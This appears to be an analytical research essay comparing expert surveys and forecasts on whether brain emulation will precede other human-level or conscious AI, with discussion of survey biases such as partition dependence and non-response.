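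But not every recent survey gives earlier dates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the answers that a panel including AI scientists, economists and policy researchers gave in April and May 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If this happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. These dates are later than those in the 2024 survey, even though the panel's definition of AGI covers only non-physical work and so AGI should arrive before HLMI. The choice of respondents and the way the organisers combine their answers seem to matter at least as much as the definition.

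Multiplying the panel's probability for each date by 80% gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050, 60% by 2065 and 80% by 2100. With linear interpolation between these points, the chance that emulation comes first is about 10% if AGI arrives soon after 2100 in the remaining 20% of cases, and about 22% if it never arrives in those cases.

### How much depends on the tails

The panel did not say what happens after 2100 in the 20% of futures without AGI, and the assumption made about those futures is enough to more than double the result. The HLMI calculation has the same weakness. Its curve leaves only a 5% chance that HLMI has not arrived by 2125, and less than 1% by 2200. Another curve fits the 2027 and 2047 dates equally well but gives a 10% chance that HLMI never arrives and places the remaining probability slightly earlier. This curve raises the 9% estimate to 15%, because emulation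 then has two centuries to arrive first in the futures where other AI never reaches human level.

The same change to the full-automation curve makes almost no difference to the result, which stays at about 45%, because that curve already leaves a 27% chance that full automation has not arrived by 2200. The full-automation result depends more on the late part of the emulation forecast. If we treat the neuroscientists' 62% as the maximum chance that anybody ever emulates a human, and keep their dates up to 2125 the same, the full-automation result drops from 45% to 35%, while the HLMI result drops only from 9.1% to 8.5%.

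The estimated chance that emulation comes before HLMI also depends on the early part of the emulation curve. Starting the curve in 2025 instead of 2045 raises the estimate to 10.6%, and delaying the entire first 10% of probability until 2075 lowers it to 7.8%. The survey's fixed menu of answers has a similar effect, because a median answer of "2125" could stand for anything from about 2110 to 2137, which moves the estimate between 10% and 8%.

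### What independence hides

Multiplying the two chances assumes that the arrival dates of emulation and other AI are independent. They probably aren't, because HLMI could do neuroscience. The median AI researcher in the 2023 survey gave a 20% chance that technological progress would be dramatically faster worldwide two years after HLMI, and an 80% chance after thirty years. If progress did speed up that much, many of the earliest emulations would come soon after HLMI and because of it.

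Some neuroscientists may have allowed for help from HLMI when they chose their dates. Their dates would then reflect some futures in which emulation comes early but after HLMI, and the calculation wrongly counts some of these as futures in which emulation might come first. If half of the 10% chance of emulation before 2075 depends on help from HLMI, the total falls from 9% to about 7%.

A war or economic collapse that halted research everywhere would also link the two dates, because it would delay both HLMI and emulation. The calculation makes emulation most likely to come first in futures where HLMI is very late, but in these futures emulation would be late too. Respondents to the HLMI question were told to assume undisturbed science, so their dates exclude such futures. The emulation question as published had no such condition, so the neuroscientists' dates may already include some delay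 from this cause.

In the extreme case, both technologies always speed up and slow down together, so the fastest tenth of futures for AI is also the fastest tenth for emulation, and so on down to the slowest. The chance that emulation comes before HLMI then falls from 9% to about zero, because HLMI's 10%, 50% and extrapolated 90% dates (2027, 2047 and 2103) are all earlier than emulation's. The chance that emulation comes before full automation falls from 45% to about 32%, and it does so only in the slower futures, after about 2140.

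Obstacles that affect only AI would raise the odds instead. A ban on training very large models, or an insurmountable technical limit, would not slow neuroscience and might send money and researchers towards it. Someone who thinks such an obstacle is the most likely reason for a long delay in AI has reason to put the odds above 9%. But help from HLMI and a general halt both lower the figure.

### Medians are not a person

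The neuroscientists' three human dates are separate medians, and possibly no respondent gave all three. Three invented neuroscientists show how this can happen:

| | 10% | 50% | 90% | Chance emulation beats HLMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2055 | 2075 | 2095 | 23% |
| Second | 2075 | 2150 | Never | 7% |
| Third | 2095 | 2125 | 2200 | 7% |
| Medians | 2075 | 2125 | 2200 | 9% |

The last column uses the 2023 HLMI curve. The medians match the real survey's, but none of the three people holds that combination of views. The average of their individual chances is about 12.5%, above the 9% that the medians give, because the first person's early dates raise the average a lot but barely affect the medians.

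Grace and colleagues combined the AI answers differently, by averaging everyone's whole probability curve, so a few people with very early or very late dates affect the result. The 9% therefore pairs something like a group average for AI with medians for emulation. A better calculation would use each neuroscientist's own three dates to find the chance that emulation comes first, and then average those chances.

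## The 2025 survey on the first conscious computer system

In *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 participants in February and March 2025 to divide 100% among the possible routes to the first conscious computer system. Their answers show how each person compared the routes, which combining dates from two separate surveys cannot show. However, the first conscious system need not be the first with human-level abilities. On average, participants gave brain simulation an 18% chance of coming first, or about 23% if somebody eventually creates a conscious system of any kind.

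Eighteen of the participants researched digital minds, 18 worked in AI research or policy, and 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. Another seven were professional forecasters, and four claimed no specific expertise. Caviola and Saad found them through research groups, academic networks, AI organisations and their professional contacts, and by writing to people who had published on consciousness or AI welfare. The median participant took 68 minutes.

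### What counted as a digital mind

Caviola and Saad defined a "digital mind" as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience, such as feeling pain or seeing a colour. They asked participants to consider only systems whose capacity for welfare, meaning how well or badly life can go for them, was at least roughly as high as a typical human's.

Participants in the *Forecasting Digital Minds Takeoff Scenarios* questionnaire (Caviola and Saad, 2025) first had to pick out the digital minds from four examples. An AI that could do virtually all economically useful tasks was a wrong answer, because nothing in its description implied that it was conscious. One correct answer was a human brain emulation that could experience everything a biological human does.

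In PRISM's interview *A Future with Digital Minds?*, Caviola said that a digital mind could have a strong capacity for experience without much cognitive sophistication, though some survey participants may have assumed otherwise.

### Possible in principle and first in practice

Participants gave the probability that each type of system could be conscious in principle, and then the probability that each would be the first digital mind, with a separate box for "never".

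| Type of system | Possible in principle, median | First to exist, median | First to exist, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning | 70% | 50% | 47.1% |
| Brain simulation | 88% | 15% | 18.0% |
| Other, such as neuromorphic or quantum | 85% | 10% | 12.2% |
| No digital mind ever | | 20% | 24.5% |

The category "brain simulation" is wider than emulation. The questionnaire gave "whole-brain emulations of human or animal brains" as examples, so an animal emulation could also count as the first conscious computer system if its capacity for welfare was high enough.

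Many participants thought that consciousness depends on how a brain functions, so a computer that reproduces those functions closely enough should be conscious too. Some supported this with a thought experiment in which surgeons replace a brain's cells one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. The person's thinking would not change at any step, so it seems implausible that their experience would fade away.

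Participants were less sure about machine learning. Some doubted that such systems can have the right kind of feedback, or that developers will give them the self-monitoring that seems to accompany experience. Others pointed out that a machine-learning system can in principle approximate any computation, including the one an emulation performs. If everyone had accepted that argument, machine learning would have scored at least as high as brain simulation on the first question. It scored lower, probably because most participants had more ordinary systems in mind.

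One serious theory, integrated information theory, implies that emulations would not be conscious. It holds that consciousness depends on a system's physical cause-and-effect structure, not on the software it runs. In *Consciousness* (2014), Tononi and Koch compare a simulated brain to a simulated star, which does not bend space-time around the computer. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) reports that the philosopher David Chalmers has asked why the computer itself would not be conscious on this theory, since it too has a causal structure. Tononi and Koch suspect that an ordinary computer would break down into many tiny units, each with very little integrated information.

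*What we are is more than what we do* (2021) argues that a silicon brain could still qualify as a digital mind if its hardware were wired much like a natural brain. Someone who accepts the theory should therefore consider neuromorphic hardware much more likely to produce a digital mind than an emulation on a standard computer, which could do everything a person can and still not count as one.

### The chance if a digital mind is ever created

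The 18.0% for brain simulation is a share of all futures, including those without any digital minds. Without them, it becomes

18.0 / (47.1 + 18.0 + 12.2) = 23.3%.

The same calculation with the medians gives 15/75, or 20%, but medians of separate answers need not sum to 100%, and these sum to only 95%.

The means add up to 101.8%, although each participant's answers were supposed to total 100%, probably because some participants left boxes blank. Caviola and Saad published correlations between these answers and participants' skill at predicting their peers, and judging by the p-values, slightly fewer people filled in "never" and "other" than the remaining two boxes. If the blanks meant zero and were about as common in the whole sample as in the data behind those correlations, the corrected means add up to almost exactly 100%, and the conditional figure for brain simulation stays at about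 23%.

That figure gives more weight to people who expect digital minds to exist. Suppose one participant gives 90% to "never", 9% to brain simulation and 1% to machine learning, while another gives 10% to brain simulation and 90% to machine learning. Their probabilities for brain simulation, assuming digital minds are created, are 90% and 10%, which average 50%. Averaging their answers first and then calculating the probability gives 17%. Caviola and Saad have released their data, so anyone can work out the average of the individual figures, which might differ noticeably from 23%.

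Participants' answers about dates imply some chance that brain simulation will produce the first digital mind before 2100. On average, they gave a 70.7% chance that anyone will ever create a digital mind and a 62.6% chance that it will happen by 2100, leaving 8.1% for later. If brain simulation has an 18% chance of coming first, at least about 10 points of that must fall before 2100. The average answer for "never" was slightly lower in the question about types than in the earlier question, and using it reduces the 10 points to about 5.

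### Conscious first or capable first

Someone who is certain that machine learning will reach human-level ability first can still give emulation a large share of this forecast. For example, a participant might expect AI developers to build human-level systems by 2035 and see a 40% chance that these systems, or their successors, will be the first digital minds. She might give emulation a 30% chance of being first, because neuroscientists may eventually emulate a person if machine-learning systems never become conscious. The remaining 30% might be 5% for other designs and 25% for "never". Emulation then has a 40% chance of being the first digital mind if there ever is one, even though she gives it no chance of being the first human-level AI.

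The error can also go the other way. Another participant might expect that a machine-learning system with intense feelings but modest abilities will come first, and that a public outcry will then lead to a ban on further AI development. Neuroscientists, unaffected by the ban, could then produce the first human-level AI by emulating a brain. This participant would give emulation almost no chance of being the first digital mind but a good chance of being the first human-level AI.

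Caviola and Saad asked participants how likely it was that digital minds would arrive before AGI, by which they meant an AI at least as good as people at nearly every economically valuable task. They report that 89% of participants thought this unlikely. The median answer was 27.5%, with the largest group of answers at or near 0% and a second group around 50%.

This question was also unconditional, though at least one participant wasn't sure of that. The mean answer was 30.7%, compared with 70.7% for a digital mind ever existing. On average, participants therefore gave roughly a 31% chance of a digital mind before AGI, a 40% chance of one at the same time or later, and a 29% chance of none. These averages imply about a 43% chance that a digital mind would precede AGI if one is ever created. That is much less one-sided than "89% thought it unlikely" makes it sound.

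These answers set a loose upper limit on the chance that emulation reaches human level first. If the first human-level emulation were conscious, and participants did not count emulations as AGI, it would be a digital mind that existed before AGI. The average probability of emulation coming first therefore can't exceed 30.7%. It is probably much lower, because the 30.7% also covers conscious machine-learning systems that fall short of AGI. None of the reasons that Caviola and Saad list for expecting an early digital mind involves emulation.

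The ceiling no longer applies if an emulation can itself be the first AGI, since neither would then come before the other. At least one participant seems to have had this possibility in mind. Caviola told PRISM that the definition of AGI may have been too imprecise and that people may have read it differently.

AI researchers also tend to separate ability from consciousness. In *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025) asked 582 of them in May 2024 whether an AI would need subjective experience to match humans at various tasks, including the work of a therapist or a judge. There was no task for which a majority thought so.

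The two events also differ in how easily people could recognize them. Developers can test whether a system does a job as well as a person. Down To Earth's *Why AI consciousness could become the next great societal divide* points out that experts have many competing theories of consciousness and no agreed way to choose between them. People might never agree on which system was the first digital mind.

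### Reasons for and against emulation

Participants' written comments explain why brain simulation scored well as a route that could work in principle but poorly as the one likely to come first. Machine-learning systems already exist and companies spend heavily on improving them, whereas emulation still lacks adequate scanning and hardware. One participant cited the Human Brain Project, a large European programme that ran from 2013 to 2023, as brain simulation work that failed to meet its goals. Some thought that funders now prefer AI projects with clearer commercial prospects.

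Several respondents expected emulation only in the distant future or after AGI, which fits the neuroscientists' median date of 2125. A long wait also leaves more time for a catastrophe that ends the research. One respondent commented that emulation could come before AGI only if governments or companies coordinated a halt to AGI based on machine learning.

The case for emulation coming first rested mainly on the possibility that machine learning would fail to produce consciousness. Participants thought an emulation, if anyone built one, would be more likely to have experiences than a machine-learning system. An emulation could therefore be the first digital mind if conscious machine learning "hits a wall", even if machine-learning systems kept getting more capable. The desire to upload people would give developers a reason to pursue emulation, and advanced AI could speed up the work.

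The 18% is especially hard to use as a forecast about human-level AI because advanced AI could help to develop brain emulation. If AGI arrives without being conscious and then helps neuroscientists emulate a brain, the emulation would be the first conscious computer system but would come after human-level AI. In their commentary on the results, Caviola and Saad likewise say that timelines for emulation are long but that AI-driven progress may shorten them.

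### Who is over-represented

Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important. Most participants reported ties to communities that take the subject seriously. Of the 52 participants who rated their connection to people active on LessWrong, the EA Forum or the Alignment Forum, three websites popular with people concerned about advanced AI, at least half chose the maximum of 7. Those who agreed to be named include Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the emulation roadmap and helped run the 2011 Oxford poll.

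The survey would probably also have given later dates if forecasters had made up a larger share of the sample. The median forecaster gave a 15% chance of a digital mind by 2040, while the medians for AI experts and digital minds researchers were about 50%. The sample included only seven forecasters, so the size of this gap is uncertain.

The effect of the selection on emulation's share is harder to judge. People who are too confident that computers can be conscious will put too little probability on "never" and too much on the three types of system. But a more sceptical group might doubt machine learning more than brain simulation. Suppose such a group halved machine learning's 47.1% and cut the other two types by a third. Brain simulation would fall from 18% to 12%, but its chance of coming first if a digital mind ever exists would rise from 23% to about 27%.

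Saad gives digital minds about a 60% chance of being possible in principle, compared with the participants' median of 90%. Caviola told PRISM that the estimates might be somewhat inflated, but also that studying the subject may lead people to think digital minds more likely. As a check, the survey report refers readers to the larger study by Dreksler and colleagues, who recruited researchers through their publications at leading AI venues. Half of those asked about fixed dates gave at least a 70% chance of conscious AI by 2100, close to Caviola and Saad's median of 65%. This gives some support to the dates, but Dreksler and colleagues asked only about AI systems and did not ask which type would come first, so their results can't show whether the 18% for brain simulation is too high or too low.

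Some later summaries make the results look firmer or narrower than they are. Techopedia's *Sentient AI Could Exist by 2100, 65% of Researchers Say* presents a median probability as a share of researchers. About half the participants gave a probability of 65% or more, and one cannot tell from the median how many thought a digital mind more likely than not. In *Digital Minds in 2025*, a review of the year, the survey team describes the forecasts as being about "conscious AI", which could lead readers to overlook that the definition includes brain simulations.

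## How wording and choice of respondents change the answers

The six exercises differed in the event in question, the form of the answers and the people who gave them.

| Year | Respondents | Event | Form of answer | Figure for emulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 32 people at an Oxford conference | How closely the first human-level machine intelligence will resemble a brain | Circle one of three options | 25% of votes |
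| 2011 | Participants in a New York workshop | What follows if each route comes first | Group judgement | None, but neuromorphic AI would probably arrive before emulation |
| 2012–2013 | 170 replies from four groups, mostly AI researchers | Which approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence | Tick any of 17 options | 29% of respondents (0% to 46% by group) |
| Since 2016 | 434 Metaculus users | Whether emulation will be the first human-level AI, if any arrives before 2060 | A probability, open to revision | 1.3% in October 2025 |
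| 2024 | 312 neuroscientists, of whom 230 finished | When somebody will emulate a human brain | Years for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance | 2125 for a 50% chance |
| 2025 | 67 people with relevant expertise | Which type of system will be the first conscious one | Divide 100% among three types and "never" | 18% on average |

Only the Metaculus users and the 2025 participants gave a probability that emulation would come first, and the 2025 participants were asked about the first to achieve consciousness. The other figures are shares of votes or of ticked boxes, except for one, which is a date. Two rows can therefore differ because of the event asked about, the form of the answer, the respondents or the year, and usually several of these differ at once.

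### How a list of options affects estimates

People's estimates depend on which possibilities a list names. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested this in *Fault Trees* with a diagram of reasons a car might not start. According to *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980), 93 students saw the full diagram, which had six named causes and a seventh branch for all other problems. Two smaller groups saw a diagram with only three of the named causes. Everyone read that the named causes probably did not cover every possibility, then estimated how many of every 100 delayed trips were due to each branch.

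If people had noticed what was missing, they would have counted those failures under "other". The table's third column shows how large "other" should then have been, based on the answers of similar people who saw the full diagram.

| Who saw the shorter diagram | Causes left out | "Other" should have been | "Other" was |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 46.8% | 14.0% |
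| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| 16 car mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 44.1% | 21.5% |

The mechanics had about 15 years of experience on average, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. The mechanics did somewhat better, though, moving about 41% of the failures that belonged to the missing branches to "other", compared with 16% for students with the same diagram. The difference is uncertain because there were so few mechanics, but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also found that people who knew more about the subject made a smaller error, though they still didn't fully correct for it.

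Fischhoff and colleagues found that people thought a cause was more important when a diagram showed it as two branches rather than one.

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offered a general explanation. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that a more detailed description brings more evidence to mind. "Death in an accident" covers the same cases as a list that names traffic accidents, drowning, electrocution and any other accident, but the list usually gets a higher probability. In the theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is

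P(A, B) = s(A) / [s(A) + s(B)],

where s is the support, or strength of evidence, that a description calls up. Suppose that "emulation" has a support of 1 and "some other kind of AI" has 4. Emulation then gets 1/5, or 20%. If the question instead names machine learning, neuromorphic AI and hand-written programs, the support for the alternatives might rise to 6, and emulation would fall to 1/7, or 14%. Nobody would have learned anything new about brains or computers.

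Tversky and Koehler also found that the effect was stronger for probabilities than for frequencies. The students with the car diagram estimated a frequency, the number of trips out of 100. The first human-level AI will arrive only once, so experts have to estimate a probability, and their answers may be more sensitive to wording than the students' were.

### The pull towards an even split

Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis*, examined a related effect called partition dependence, in which people's probability judgments lean towards an even split over whatever options the question lists. They suggested that people start by giving every option the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. In five studies, they found the effect for both separate events and continuous quantities. It was weaker among people who knew more about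 the subject, but even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

A simple version of this idea treats a judged probability as a weighted average of the even split and the person's real belief, much like the model in *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables*. If there are n options, b is the belief and w is the weight on the even split, then

judged probability = w × (1/n) + (1 − w) × b.

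Suppose someone believes emulation has a 5% chance of coming first but gives 30% weight to an even split across the options. The 30% is invented to illustrate how much the number of options could matter.

| Options that share the 100% | Even split | Judged probability of emulation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 18.5% |
| 3 | 33.3% | 13.5% |
| 4 | 25% | 11.0% |
| 17 | 5.9% | 5.3% |

The pull towards an even split can't fully explain the car experiment. An even split over four branches gives "other" 25%, so the pull should have brought the students' 46.8% down towards 25% and no further. The figure was 14.0%, which suggests that they also forgot the causes they couldn't see. Conversely, Fox and Clemen argue that forgetting, unclear categories and a wish to please the experimenter do not fully explain the drift towards an even split.

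### One box in three, one box in seventeen

The formula applies most directly to Caviola and Saad's survey, in which participants divided 100% among four boxes. If the even split had a weight of 30%, their average of 18% for brain simulation would correspond to a real belief of 15%. With a weight of 50%, it would correspond to 11%. Partition dependence could have raised the figure by several points, but turning a belief near Metaculus's 1.3% into 18% would require a weight of about 70%.

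Respondents to this survey may also have forgotten some possibilities. The survey mentioned neuromorphic systems only as an example within the "other" box, and the car experiment suggests that people assign too little probability to a cause that has no branch of its own. Respondents may have assigned some of the probability they would otherwise have given neuromorphic systems to brain simulation.

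The Metaculus question has two possible answers, so the pull towards an even split should move forecasts towards 50%. The crowd's forecast of 1.3% leaves almost no room for that pull. If the forecast came from one person following the formula, the weight on the even split could be at most 2.6%, even if that person believed emulation had no chance at all. This may be because forecasters lose points for carelessness, or because people who join a forecasting website are used to very low probabilities.

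In the 2011 Oxford poll, people circled one of three options and gave no probabilities. If partition dependence simply moves each person's beliefs closer to an even split, it does not change which option they consider most likely, so it would not have changed any votes. Fox, Ratner and Lieb (2005), in *How subjective grouping of options influences choice and allocation*, found that the grouping of options affects choices as well as probabilities. But they attributed this to people's preference for spreading their choices across options, which the poll's respondents could not do because they had only one vote each.

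The three boxes also mattered because respondents with no firm opinion still had to circle one. If 15 of the 32 had no real view and circled at random, about 5 of them would have chosen emulation, leaving only 3 considered votes for it out of 17, or 18%. Guessing alone would produce 33%, which is above the actual result of 25%, so guessing may well have raised that result.

Müller and Bostrom let respondents tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. Someone who had never heard of emulation could leave it unticked, and the ticks did not have to add up to a fixed total, so the number of options did not pull emulation towards one seventeenth. Overall, 29% of respondents ticked emulation, close to the average of 28% across all options. But every group whose result is known was well away from that average, with 46% ticking emulation in one group and nobody ticking it in another.

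Dividing a route into parts also has different effects in the two formats. If Sandberg and Bostrom had split "completely artificial" into machine learning and hand-written programs, its 12 votes might have divided six and six, putting emulation second with 8. In the later survey, neural networks, large datasets and faster hardware all had their own boxes, but respondents who ticked them could still tick emulation. A long list could still have reduced emulation's share if people got tired or limited themselves to four or five ticks.

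### Where emulation stops and neuromorphic AI starts

How a survey separates emulation from other routes could change the results much more than the number of answer options. For example, a simulated generic brain that isn't a copy of any particular person's could count as emulation on the 2011 form but not in the 2024 survey of neuroscientists. Metaculus's rules don't settle whether it would count.

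The next table shows what happens if brain-inspired AI counts together with emulation.

| Survey | Emulation only | Emulation or brain-inspired AI |
|---|---|---|
| 2011 Oxford poll, share of votes | 25% | 62.5% |
| 2012–2013 survey, share of respondents | 29% | 42% to 71% |
| 2025 survey, average probability | 18% | 18% to 30% |

For 2011, the wider category adds the 12 people who circled "substantially inspired by biology". In Müller and Bostrom's survey, it adds "algorithms revealed by computational neuroscience", which 42% of respondents ticked. The published figures do not show how many people ticked both boxes, so the combined share could be anywhere from 42%, if everyone who chose emulation also chose the algorithms, to 71%, if nobody chose both. For 2025, the upper figure includes the entire "other" category, whose examples also included quantum systems.

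Few respondents would have had the widest category in mind, but even a small shift in the boundary could change the result. If 4 of the 12 people who chose the middle category in the 2011 poll had been expecting a generic simulated brain and had counted it as emulation, emulation would have tied with "completely artificial" at 12 votes each.

The definition of emulation probably matters most for people who expect neuroscience to lead to AI. One such respondent might give 3% to a copy of a particular person, 10% to a generic simulated brain and 30% to a system that borrows only the brain's learning rules. Their answer would then be 3%, 13% or 43%, depending on how many of these count as emulation. Someone who expects AI to come from training large neural networks on text would give all three little probability, so their answer would barely change with the definition. A loose definition therefore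 increases apparent disagreement between the two kinds of respondent, even if they agree about exact copies of individual brains.

### People who did not answer

Non-response bias is the error that arises when those who answer a survey differ in opinion from those who don't. It depends on how many people stay silent and how different they are. If r is the response rate, then

observed share − true share = (1 − r) × (share among those who answered − share among those who didn't).

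Roughly 85 people could have answered the 2011 Oxford poll, and 32 answered the question about the type of AI, so about 62% did not. If those who didn't answer were half as likely to choose emulation as those who did (12.5% instead of 25%), the share in the whole group would be about 17%.

Nobody knows how much the people who didn't answer differed from those who did. Eight people chose emulation and about 53 gave no answer, so the true share among all 85 was between 9% (8/85), if none of the 53 would have chosen it, and 72% (61/85), if all of them would have. This range doesn't include sampling error, and it holds whatever people's reasons for not answering.

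The same calculation also gives wide ranges for two of the groups in Müller and Bostrom's survey. The count of 33 ticks in the AGI group is inferred from the group's published percentage.

| Group | Ticked emulation | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford conference, 2011 | 8 of 32 (25%) | 9% | 72% |
| AGI conferences, 2012 | 33 of 72 (46%) | 30% | 65% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors, 2013 | 0 of 29 (0%) | 0% | 71% |

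The ranges for the last two groups overlap, so nonresponse could in principle explain the whole gap between 0% and 46%. That would require all 39 members of the AGI group who didn't respond to have left emulation unticked, and at least 30 of the 71 authors who didn't respond to have ticked it, when none of the 29 who responded did. It is hard to believe that there was no gap, though its size is uncertain.

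If more than half of the people invited to a survey don't reply, their missing answers could put the median date anywhere. More than nine in ten of the neuroscientists invited in 2024 didn't reply, so their median date of 2125 has no useful worst-case limits. Confidence in that date requires reasons to think that those who didn't reply held similar views.

Müller and Bostrom worried that people who considered human-level AI unlikely, or thought the idea confused, would be less willing to take part, and they made the only direct attempt in this group of surveys to find out. Their letter to the most-cited authors asked people to reply even if they considered the exercise futile or misguided. Dreyfus, who had been a keynote speaker at one of their conferences, still refused. "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire," he told them, adding that it was a waste of time.

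They then chose 28 people at random from those who had not replied, 11 from the conference on the philosophy and theory of AI and 17 from the most-cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The two from the most-cited group gave about 2025 as the date for an even chance of high-level machine intelligence, compared with their group's median of 2050. The one from the conference gave a date later than the conference group's median but earlier than its mean.

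Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected AI later, but acknowledged that three answers were too few for confidence. The evidence may be even weaker than they acknowledged, because the other 25 ignored a third or fourth request, so the three who answered probably resembled the original respondents more than the rest did. The comparison also covers only the dates. Nothing published shows whether any of the three chose emulation, so the follow-up has no bearing on the 0%.

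Later surveys of AI researchers checked for bias by comparing the careers, not the opinions, of those who replied and those who didn't. For *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), researchers invited 1,634 authors from two machine learning conferences, and 21% replied. The invitation did not mention the subject, which should have meant fewer people took part because they felt strongly about it. On average, those who replied had fewer citations than a sample of those who didn't (about 2,700 against 4,500) and less time in the field (8.6 years against 11.1). In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues also found that less-cited researchers and those in universities were more likely to reply to their 2019 survey, but they saw no worrying bias overall.

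The choice of respondents probably has little effect on estimates of when AI will arrive, because neither citations nor seniority predicted the answers in the 2016 survey. It may matter more for emulation. The most-cited authors were the only group in which nobody selected emulation, so a survey that reaches too few of them might exaggerate support for it.

Zhang and colleagues also contacted the 2016 respondents again and matched 49 of them to their earlier answers. In 2016, those 49 had given 2062 as the date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence, while the date for all respondents was 2058. With so few people, the four-year difference may be due to chance. But comparing the returning group's later answers with those of the full 2016 sample would have made this difference look like a change of mind.

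### Whose expertise counts

Judging which route will come first requires knowing how long emulation and other kinds of AI will each take, and how much progress on one will help the other. Neuroscientists understand the difficulties of scanning a brain and working out what its parts do, while AI researchers know more about what trained systems can do and what limits them. Few people have both kinds of knowledge, and no survey has specifically sought them out.

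Of the 170 replies to the survey by Müller and Bostrom, 107 came from computer scientists, 20 from philosophers, 14 from psychologists or cognitive scientists, and only three from people whose main field was biology, physiology or neuroscience. Respondents rated their own expertise on the survey's questions at an average of 5.85 on a scale from 0 to 9, but they weren't asked how much they knew about brain scanning. The 2024 survey did include neuroscientists, but they gave no opinion about AI.

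An expert in either neuroscience or AI is more or less a layperson in the other field. People who know less about a subject depend more on the options a survey lists, so the wording affects their answers more. A neuroscientist may not notice that a list of routes to AI leaves out an important training method, and an AI researcher may not notice that "emulation" covers both a copy of a person and a rough simulation of a mouse.

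Whether expertise in AI or neuroscience is more useful depends on how soon other routes could lead to human-level AI. Someone confident that machine learning will reach human level by 2035 only needs to know whether emulation could arrive before then. Most neuroscientists could rule that out, since their median date for even a 10% chance of an emulated mouse was 2045. The remaining disagreement is about AI, so AI researchers are the better people to ask. If human-level AI might take until 2125, the answer depends on what neuroscience will achieve over a century, and knowledge of present-day AI is much less helpful.

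AI researchers also disagree with each other, which is a reason not to overstate their advantage. In the 2016 survey, those who had been undergraduates in Asia gave human-level AI an even chance within 30 years, while those who had been undergraduates in North America gave it an even chance within 74. They differed much less about the near future. Both groups expected machines to be able to replace truck drivers in a little over ten years, but their estimates for the automation of every occupation were 64 years apart. The two groups probably knew similar amounts about current technology, but they disagreed most on the questions where that knowledge was least useful.

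The type of AI expert surveyed mattered far less. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* compares its machine learning researchers, whose median date was 2057, with the AI experts Walsh surveyed, who gave 2061, and his roboticists, who gave 2065. The paper warns that experts who agree about dates might still differ on other topics. Emulation is one such topic, since Müller and Bostrom's most-cited group and AGI group differed on it even though their dates were only ten years apart.

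The regional gap would greatly change the chance that emulation comes first. The table combines the emulation dates the neuroscientists gave in 2024 with the AI dates the two groups gave in 2016. It assumes, as before, that the arrival dates of emulation and AI are independent and that the chance of AI not having arrived halves at regular intervals.

| AI dates from researchers who studied in | Years to an even chance of AI | Chance that emulation comes first |
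|---|---|---|
| Asia | 30 | 11% |
| North America | 74 | 35% |

The AI dates are outdated, so neither percentage is a serious forecast for today, but the comparison shows how much a survey organiser could have changed the result in 2016 by inviting more people from one region. Zhang and colleagues found a similar regional difference in 2019, with timelines 49% shorter among people who had studied in Asia. But when their analysis also included the form of the question, that was the only significant predictor. People who gave years for fixed probabilities had timelines 57% shorter than people who gave probabilities for fixed years.

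On some questions, expertise seems to make no difference to the typical answer. Dreksler and colleagues asked AI researchers and the American public when AI systems would have subjective experience, and Caviola and Saad note that the median year for a 50% chance was 2050 in both groups. Nobody has a tested way to detect experience in a machine, so the researchers' technical knowledge may not have helped much. Whether emulation will come first is a less speculative question, but respondents still have to guess how long it will take to interpret a brain scan, which nobody has done for a human brain.

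### How much each factor can explain

The 0% and 46% figures came from the same question on the same survey form, so differences in wording can't explain the gap. It must come from who belonged to the groups, who replied, how familiar they were with emulation, or what they understood by the term. The choice of respondents can therefore change the share of people who tick a box by more than 40 percentage points. The probabilities the groups had in mind may have been much closer than that. If half of one group gave emulation a 5% chance and ticked it as a possible contributor, while everyone in the other group gave it 2% and left it blank, the survey results would look much the same.

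The form of the question explains more of the difference between the 2011 poll and Metaculus. The 2011 votes were compatible with an average probability as low as 8%, so asking for probabilities might have lowered the 2011 figure of 25% by up to 17 points. At least 7 of the 24 points between that figure and Metaculus's 1.3% must therefore have another source. The Metaculus users were different people, their question has a 2060 cut-off, and they had seen years of progress in machine learning since the Oxford poll.

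We can't calculate how much the form of the question contributed to the difference between the 29% in Müller and Bostrom's survey and the Metaculus figure. Respondents ticked answers, and a tick doesn't limit the probability they had in mind, so the form could explain all of the difference or none of it. The 18% from 2025 probably differs from the Metaculus figure mainly because the question was about consciousness instead of human-level ability. Partition dependence and the broad definition of brain simulation probably each added a few points.

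The clearest evidence about wording comes from questions on AI alone. The neuroscientists' dates imply a 9% chance that emulation comes first if AI researchers were asked about all tasks, and a 45% chance if they were asked about all occupations. The 2016 survey had already found a similar gap, with a 50% chance of AI handling all tasks within 45 years and all occupations within 122. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* reports that respondents received a random selection of the questions, so the gap is unlikely to be due only to who answered which one.

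No published study appears to have randomly assigned people different wordings of the emulation question. Without one, nobody can tell how the Oxford conference participants would have answered if they had divided 100% among the same three options, or whether the most-cited AI authors would have ticked emulation more often after reading a definition. None of the surveys asked the same group the same emulation question twice, so the effect of asking different people can't be separated from the effect of asking in a different year.

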